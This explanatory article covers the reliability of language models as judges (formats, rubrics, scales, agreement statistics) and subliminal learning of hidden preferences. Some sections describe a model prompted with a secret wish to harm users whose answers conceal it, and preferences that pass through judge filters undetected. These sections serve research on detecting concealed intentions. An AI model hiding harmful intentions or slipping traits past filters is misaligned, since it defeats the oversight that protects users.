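# Language models as judges: how reliable they are, and whether they can detect hidden preferences in text

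## What a model judge does and what a hidden preference is

Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People also use them as judges, to assess text, including text from other models. A judge's output, called the verdict, can be a score, a choice between two answers or a label, usually with a few sentences of reasons. Researchers and companies use judges to rank new models, clean collections of text and supply the scores on which other models train. The judge does this in place of a human reader, so its errors and preferences affect those rankings, collections and models. The preferences are harder to detect, because a model can have one that no reader can see in the text it produces.

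### One judgment from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that includes every step of model judging, and a mistake. Two chatbots were asked for the total cost of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One answered $115 and the other $295, but the correct total is $280.

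The researchers gave GPT-4 the question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. They told it to judge impartially on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation, then give its verdict as A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. It worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and chose Assistant B. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the two answers, it got the correct total of $280. Seeing a wrong answer seems to have biased its arithmetic towards that answer.

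A program can then pick the letter out of the reply, so the verdict can be used as data. In a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, Assistant B gets a win. In a filter, the verdict decides whether a text stays in a collection. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 this way to screen out lists of numbers that looked as if a cat-loving model had written them. In training, the chosen and rejected answers form a pair, and the developer adjusts a model to make answers like the chosen one more probable, so training on the bookshop verdict would have rewarded a wrong sum.

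This was a pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 give pointwise scores, in which the judge sees one answer and rates it on a fixed scale, in their case from 1 to 10.

### Where the practice came from

Several groups were trying out model judges in early 2023. Zheng and colleagues added a systematic comparison with human raters, using two sources of questions. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models, vote for the better reply and only then learn which models they were. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81%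 of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and two raters who guessed would agree half the time. People still acted on the result, and by late June the public ranking in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed MT-Bench scores given by GPT-4 next to ratings from 42,000 human votes.

Human rating is slow and expensive, and the automatic tests of the time, mostly multiple-choice questions or short answers that a program could check, missed much of what people liked about chatbots. A model judge can grade open-ended answers cheaply and write down its reasons for a person to inspect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the method's spread from these two sources through later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench into hundreds of commercial systems. Judges are now also used to prepare training data, and *Regularization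 Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering training text and labelling preferences among the jobs that models do for other models. Zheng and colleagues had already found that the order or length of the answers could change a judge's verdict, but these early warnings spread more slowly than the method.

### Models, prompts and probabilities

A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant. In another example, Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, to explain how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life and to give three examples. It repeated phrases about increasing the money supply. The same researchers had made Vicuna-13B by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, in this case conversations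 that users had shared. Vicuna-13B gave three sensible examples, on interest rates, inflation and employment. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B scored 52.1. GPT-4 gave their MT-Bench answers 2.61 and 6.39 out of 10, respectively.

A base model continues text and may not follow instructions, so experimenters have to phrase requests to it differently. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced chat instructions with openings such as "Here is a number sequence:" followed by example numbers.

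A post-trained model usually receives a system prompt, which is instructions that come before the user's message and that the user may never see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the default one for Alibaba's Qwen as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." An experimenter can replace this with a paragraph about loving cats. Most experiments on hidden preferences install the preference this way, so the experimenter knows what the preference is, but a preference that came from training might behave differently.

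Some tests of a text depend only on how probable it is, whatever it means. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, though in practice people add the logarithms to avoid tiny numbers. If a model with one system prompt gives the two tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the reply has probability 0.10 and a log-probability of about −2.3. If the same tokens get 0.25 and 0.2 under a second system prompt, the reply has probability 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0. The difference, about 0.7, is the log-likelihood ratio. A positive ratio means the reply is more probable under the first prompt, here by a factor of two.

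The usual measure of how well such a score sorts texts is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two lists of numbers from an owl-loving model score 3 and 1, and two from a train-loving model score 2 and 0. The owl list scores higher in three of the four possible owl-train pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the test consistently ranks the cases in the wrong order. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, ran this comparison with a base model on real lists and got an AUC of 0.62 from single lists, slightly better than guessing.

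### Three questions about hidden preferences

A judge can favour something that its stated reasons leave out. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose the first, saying it was more detailed. When they swapped the order, it chose the other answer and gave the same reason. Its choice depended on the order of the answers, which neither explanation mentions. Testing for such a preference involves changing one feature of the input and checking whether the verdict changes.

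A judge may be asked to work out, from a text alone, whether its author had a preference that the text does not show. The researcher can mark the judge's answer right or wrong. Amram gave Olmo 3, a small open model, a system prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user. In the same prompt, Amram told the model that there was no opportunity for harm here and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas. For a group assignment where one member does little work, it recommended talking privately, dividing the work fairly and, if necessary, speaking to the instructor.

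The only direct way to find out whether a model's text or scores can pass its preference to another model is to train a model on them and then test it. The scores matter as well as the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased model wrote lists of numbers, and a second model, instructed to love a certain animal, only picked between the lists. Training the first model on those picks moved its stated preference towards that animal, though the strength of the effect varied from animal to animal. The picks came from token probabilities rather than written verdicts, so the setting is cleaner than everyday judging.

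A dataset can hold good evidence of its author's preference and still have no visible effect on a model trained on it. Given 30 lists, Amram's probability test distinguished the owl-lover's numbers from the train-lover's with an AUC of 0.96. But when Amram fine-tuned new copies of the model on the owl-lover's numbers, they named owls as their favourite animal at most 2% of the time. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, likewise recovered the preference from data that had failed to pass it on.

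### The owl experiment

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues published the experiment that started this line of work. As Feng and colleagues and Nief and colleagues describe it, researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then ask it only for numbers. In a typical request, they supply 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and ask for up to ten more; a typical reply begins 654, 823, 571. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher and never sees the owl prompt. When the researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, in many phrasings, it often names the owl. This effect, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait, is called subliminal learning.

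*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) points out that some leakage would be unsurprising if the student trained on the teacher's full table of probabilities for each next token. The leakage needs explaining because it also occurs when the student trains only on the numbers the teacher generated.

The effect has limits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, the preference passed between models with a common base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried the system-prompt version on four models, and only one showed a meaningful change.

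Training settings matter just as much. Nief and colleagues called the effect an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. They found that the effect peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Feng and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each add-on size, and the pattern changed. On 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the smallest add-on produced a student that named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. The effect is therefore not an artefact of LoRA, and a failed transfer under one set of training settings is weak evidence that a dataset is harmless.

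The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

### Readable traces and statistical ones

The teacher's numbers must differ somehow from ordinary ones, or the student could learn nothing from them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, distinguish two ways they might differ. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. This trace is faint, but someone who thought of it could look for it and explain it. The filter that Blank and colleagues built relies on such traces, since their instructions to the judge mention nine lives, four paws and the roughly 18 hours a day that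 a cat sleeps. The other possibility is a statistical trace, in which some numbers become slightly more probable for reasons unrelated to cats. Even a careful reader would find no meaning in it.

Ordinary prose can carry either kind of hidden preference. Amram had an owl-loving model answer the everyday dilemmas and removed every answer that mentioned animals or nature. The remaining answers still used the word "I" 56% of the time, against 4% for the same model with no special prompt. A reader couldn't identify this pattern from one answer but could notice it across many. Amram also checked many answers from the model with the secret wish to harm and found no sign of that intention. Still, the advice about the group assignment was about twice as probable under a description of a secretly harmful assistant as under one of a secretly friendly assistant.

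For the number lists, most of the evidence suggests that a statistical trace carries the preference. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, reasoning that this should weaken the transfer if the link between animal and numbers depended on meaning. The transfer instead grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. Accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student share because they began as the same model, would explain both this growth and why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. Hadley and Gultepe do not claim that noise explains the whole effect, and it may not. In one of Amram's tests, a description of a bird-loving assistant worked almost as well as a description of an owl-loving one for picking out the owl-lover's numbers, which would be hard to explain if meaning played no part in the link.

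A judge that reads for meaning can find a readable trace but will tend to miss a statistical one. The judges that Cloud and colleagues tried on their own number lists did not find the trait. It is not always clear in advance which kind of trace a text contains. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment, called phantom transfer, in which the teacher model had a preference for something like the United Kingdom and answered ordinary requests in prose. A judge that was told the target preference and instructed to flag even subtle hints of it helped clean the answers, but the preference still passed to the student. Later investigators found slight traces of the preference in the cleaned text that both people and judges could often identify, although the signal had at first seemed to have no readable meaning. So when a judge finds nothing, the text may still contain a purely statistical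 trace, or a readable one that the judge would have found if asked a better question.

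## Choosing the question, the scale and the way the verdict is read

Anyone setting up a judge has to decide what to show it, what to ask for and how to turn its reply into a number. These decisions can change which answer wins even when the judge and the answers stay the same.

### One answer or two

A pairwise comparison directly addresses the decision many users need to make, such as which of two chatbots to release, and it can detect small differences. Comparing every pair takes many judgments when there are many candidates, since ten answers need ten pointwise scores but 45 comparisons. The results can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

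A more serious problem is that comparing answers side by side can magnify differences that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and made the one the judge had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models, the preference then flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer alone.

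Pointwise scores are steadier partly because they are coarser. When the same researchers paired answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, pointwise scores correctly tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in at most 7%. But coarse scores make it harder to pick the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports ties in 24.8% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 59.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.

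The best format also depends on the judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared pairwise and pointwise judging on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. GPT-4o was more accurate with pairwise comparison (90.5%, against 88.0% with pointwise scoring), while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with pointwise scoring (79.3% against 74.2%). Pairwise comparison therefore suits a strong judge and close competitors, while pointwise scoring suits a small judge, many answers, or a setting where developers might tune a model's style to match the judge's preferences.

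### With or without a reference answer

Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot how long they can keep a DVD. The staff's answer is seven days, with one online renewal unless another reader has reserved it. The chatbot replies "Seven days." A judge can't know the library's rules without the staff's answer. Even with that answer, it can overlook the missing renewal information, because everything the chatbot said is true.

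Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how well judges catch this kind of omission. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers as incomplete when told to split the candidate answer into claims and check each one. It recognised 87% when told to split the reference into claims and look for each in the candidate. Across three judges, this second method beat a general rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's items, and the second method looks for almost exactly that kind of gap, so the gain on ordinary answers may be smaller. On common misconceptions, where the fault is a false claim rather than a missing one, checking the candidate's claims worked about as well as looking for the reference's.

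Judges also often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). This matters for a library with unusual rules. The question belongs in the prompt too. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), adding it raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with human grades from 50.0% to 54.2% on the stricter of two measures. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 68.7%.

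### One overall score or a rubric

A rubric specifies what the judge should look for, either by describing each point on a scale or by listing criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the increasingly common yes/no form, in which the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The judge then doesn't have to compare the answer with another or interpret a numerical scale.

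Such lists can make rankings more stable across judges. *Prosa* (2026) had three judges assess 16 models on 1,000 Brazilian Portuguese chats. With overall scores, the two judges that differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same place. With yes/no criteria, excluding trivially easy ones, all three judges produced the same ranking. But specific questions do not always increase agreement. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), when 19 judges read each item once, they agreed no more often on 87 specific attributes (76.5%) than on which answer was better overall (76.7%).

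*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries on four criteria. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. The rubric's wording may have contributed to the low fluency figures, because it asked for text with no formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

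Judges can be too lenient or too strict, and the direction is hard to predict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge that marked Brazilian university entrance exams using yes/no criteria was slightly too lenient. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.64 to 0.69 between the judge and each of two people, compared with 0.82 between the two people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges were stricter than human experts. Asking about each criterion in a separate call may help, but *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found only a small effect on agreement with human graders.

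### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model generates text in order, so the reasons it gives after a verdict cannot change that verdict. Asking for the reasons first lets the judge check a sum or trace a program before it decides, but uses more tokens.

How much reasoning helps a judge depends on whether there is something to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made the judge worse, partly because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports more favourable results, with reasoning judges more accurate overall and more consistent in a test of bias towards wordy answers (83.5 against 73.9).

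Stronger judges seem to benefit less from writing out their reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent without the explanation, but a few of the best models held steady or improved on hard cases. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that reasoning helped smaller judges of images and text more than larger ones.

### One judge or a panel

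A panel should cancel out individual mistakes if its members make different ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

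A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to an estimated k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Kohli points out that an earlier result favouring panels compared them with the average judge, not the best one. A panel can therefore still protect someone who doesn't know which judge is best, but human labels would identify that judge directly. A panel cannot remove a mistake that all its judges share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on tasks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other.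 Combining judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared view. Most of the gap between judges and people closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

### Which scale to use

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, from GPT-4o down to Mistral-7B, scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student and model used all three scales and could give fractions. The students waited about a week or more before rescoring a benchmark on another scale, so that they would not remember their earlier scores.

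The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is high when scores vary mainly because the items differ, and low when they vary because the raters do. Suppose people give three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, because the order and spacing match. The ICC is only 0.67, because the judge is always a point too generous. For n items and k raters, the formula is:

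ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n)

Here I measures the variation between items, R the variation between raters, and E the variation that neither explains. In the example, I = 2, R = 1.5 and E = 0, which gives 2/3.

The table shows the ICC between the students' average score and the models' average score.

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
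| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale ranked first overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The average gap between people's and models' scores was also smallest on that scale, at 11.1% of its range, against 12.2% for 0–10 and 11.5% for 0–100. The ranking of the scales mostly stayed the same when the researchers varied the randomness of two models' outputs.

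Li and colleagues suggest that the range changes how raters translate quality into numbers, but they did not test why 0–5 does best. Having fewer options cannot be the whole reason, since raters could give fractions on every scale. The human raters may be part of the reason. The six men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on 0–10, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, and Gemini and Mistral each agreed slightly better with people on 0–100. The evidence makes 0–5 a sensible default, but the type of task affects agreement far more than the scale does.

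Scores from different scales are not interchangeable either. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales and the researchers converted the scores to a common range, the average ICC was 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) relabelled a five-point scale with ranges such as 0–4 and 3–7, and most of the small models tested matched people best on the familiar 1–5.

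### The written score or the probabilities behind it

The simplest way to read a verdict is to take the number the judge writes. The alternative is to average the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it just before writing its verdict. These are probabilities of the verdict, not of the text being judged.

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. For answer A, it gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most probable score is 4 in both cases, so the judge writes 4 twice. The expected scores differ:

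- Answer A: 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8
- Answer B: 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

The written scores are tied, but B has the higher expected score. To calculate expected scores, a program keeps only the probabilities of the permitted numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. If much of the probability was on other words, the judge was not following the format and the expected score means little.

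Expected scores usually match human preferences better than the most probable scores do. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both across four judges, several formats and two datasets, and the expected score did better in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, with pointwise scores and no written reasons, using expected scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's written scores tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected scores picked the right answer 69% of the time. A finer scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most probable scores tied slightly more often with 99 points than with 9.

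*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used expected scores to reduce conflicts between a judge's pointwise scores and its pairwise choices. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Some of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, because the paper counts a tied score as a conflict whenever the pairwise comparison has a winner.

Asking a judge to write out its reasons before scoring can undo the advantage of using expected scores, because the judge then tends to put nearly all the probability on one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that, when they used expected scores, asking for a brief explanation first lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. The exception was smaller models choosing a winner directly, which often needed the explanation. These results are compatible with the gains from reasoning in maths and coding, which came from models trained to reason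 at length rather than from a short explanation on request.

Reading the probabilities can also be difficult. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) had to find the final score among other digits in the judge's reasoning, and one service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If a service returns none, the user can ask the judge several times and average the scores, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) did with eight replies. Even expected scores can miss information in the judge's internal states. Haldar and colleagues rounded expected scores and still got negative agreement on fluency, while simple classifiers that they trained on the judges' internal states and expert ratings reached 0.56 to 0.60.

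### A complete prompt

Suppose the library wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot gives better answers. Staff have written reference answers to 200 common questions, and the library can read the judge's probabilities. It could use this prompt, filling in the parts in braces:

> A member of the public asked a library's chatbot a question. Score how well the chatbot's answer conveys the information in the reference answer.
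>
> Library staff wrote the reference answer. Treat it as correct, even if it differs from what you know about other libraries.
>
> Check whether the chatbot's answer includes each fact in the reference answer, then whether it contradicts the reference. Ignore wording, length, tone, capital letters and layout.
>
> 5 = includes every fact
> 4 = leaves out only a minor detail
> 3 = answers the main question but leaves out a condition or option the person may need
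> 2 = includes some relevant facts but does not answer the main question
> 1 = includes no relevant facts
> 0 = contradicts the reference on any point
>
> Question: {question}
> Reference answer: {reference}
> Chatbot's answer: {answer}
>
> Reply with a single digit from 0 to 5 and nothing else.

The judge sees one answer at a time because the reference already supplies a standard, and because a more confident tone is less likely to sway a pointwise score. The second paragraph is meant to counter judges' tendency to rely on their training over the reference. That paragraph may not be enough, so staff should check the library's most unusual rules by hand.

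The instruction to look for each fact in the reference is meant to catch answers like "Seven days", which should get a 3. The judge does not need to list the facts. Zhang's output format put the verdict before the lists of claims, so the instruction itself probably produced most of the benefit. The line about wording and layout is only weak protection against the kind of problem that lower-case summaries may have caused. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, but the pairwise judges still favoured wordier answers.

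The scale follows the grading study, and the descriptions give each number a fixed meaning. A single digit is easy to find in the judge's output and leaves the probability spread across the possible scores, so the library can average the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the questions involved calculating fines, a reasoning model that worked through the sum first would be better. One judge is enough to start with, since the money for a panel would be better spent on staff grading a sample of answers.

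The prompt leaves out general advice such as "be as objective as possible", which can have unexpected effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that, in a test of answering questions from documents, adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut Qwen 2.5's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. The library should therefore rerun the judge on the staff-graded answers whenever it changes the prompt's wording.

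## Measuring agreement with human raters and correcting for the judge's errors

The library's staff can grade a sample of answers themselves to find out how often the judge is wrong and whether it is too lenient or too strict. They can then estimate what share of all the answers are good, including those that only the judge has graded.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose a staff member and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The staff member accepts 60 and the judge accepts 70. They both accept 50 and both reject 20. Raw agreement, the share of answers on which they give the same verdict, is therefore 70%.

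Some of this agreement would happen by luck. If the two raters marked answers at random but kept their own acceptance rates, they would both accept 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and both reject 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa shows how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, where 0.70 is the observed agreement and 0.54 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

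Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the raters' labels pooled together. In this example, alpha is 0.34. Unlike kappa, it can handle any number of raters. It can also count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5, so it would suit the library's scores from 0 to 5.

Both statistics depend on how common each label is. RewardBench's standard files always list the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A". A judge that picks A 95% of the time agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers to avoid this.

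### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The best-known result for a model judge is that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time on MT-Bench in 2023. That is a raw agreement rate that excludes ties. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, agreement on the first question of each conversation fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people, and to 63% among people.

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models from nine companies. To test consistency, some runs repeated questions or swapped the order of answers. The agreement results use a single verdict on each pair of answers. The researchers used the least random setting and, where they could, switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning.

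| Benchmark | Pairs | What the correct label reflects | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts' preferences | 0.788–0.851 | 0.376–0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness, in areas such as maths and coding | 0.645–0.964 | 0.271–0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | An answer chosen in advance as better | 0.829–0.956 | 0.616–0.898 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The next table gives the kappa and rank of six of the judges.

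| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

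Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a one-point difference can change a judge's rank. Predicting which answer people will like is also a different skill from finding an error in a proof, and Llama 3.3 70B was good at the first but poor at the second. Reasoning helps judges most in maths and coding, so the JudgeBench order might change with reasoning switched on.

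### What the gap between agreement and kappa shows

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues say this is because raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance. They put chance agreement at about one third, because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), and say that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

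A kappa of 0.48 is inconsistent with raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third, which give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, as it would be if the human raters and the judge each used the same one label more than 80% of the time. Balanced labels also keep chance agreement low, rather than raising it as the paper says.

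A better explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The paper's raw agreement excludes pairs that people marked as ties. Its kappa appears to include them, although the paper only implies this by treating MT-Bench as a three-label task.

Suppose people call 200 of 1,000 pairs ties, and the judge, which always picks a winner, matches them on 85% of the other 800. Raw agreement is 0.85 if the ties are excluded and 0.68 (680 of 1,000 pairs) if they are included. If neither the people nor the judge favour A or B overall, chance agreement with ties included is 0.40, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47, close to the published values. The assumed share of ties is plausible because in the 2023 data, at least one of two people chose a tie in about a third of first-question comparisons.

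On the 800 pairs with a winner, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 0.70. In this example, correcting for chance lowers the figure from 0.85 to 0.70, and counting the ties lowers it by another 0.23. RewardBench has no human ties, and assuming a chance agreement of one half predicts every judge's kappa there to within about 0.04.

Most of the MT-Bench gap therefore seems to come from judges and people disagreeing about which pairs are ties, so it doesn't show that most of the 85% agreement was luck. Someone comparing pairs that have a winner can expect a kappa of about 0.70 from a judge like this. The lower figure matters to someone who needs to know whether two chatbots are equally good, which people also find hard to judge. When ties are included, people agree with each other 63% of the time. With chance agreement at one third, that gives a kappa of roughly 0.45, which is within the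 range of the 21 judges.

### When people disagree with each other

If two careful people often give different labels, no judge can consistently agree with both. Researchers usually combine several ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat that label as correct, which can make judges look better than people.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three collections of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain changes to code, on a scale from 0 to 4. For half of the messages, their ratings of how well the message gave the reason for the change differed by two points or more. On those messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, while the human raters' alpha with each other was 0.40.

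This comparison favours GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is steadier than any one person's rating. The researchers therefore compared each person with the median of the other five. People then scored 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Testing a judge only on disputed items also exaggerates how well it does compared with the human raters, because selecting items the raters disagreed on guarantees that their agreement will be low. On summaries of code where all three raters gave different scores for content, the raters' alpha with each other was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45. In a test where a person took the judge's place and summaries counted as disputed if the other two raters disagreed, that person also appeared to beat the raters, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same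 test was smaller (0.26 and 0.30).

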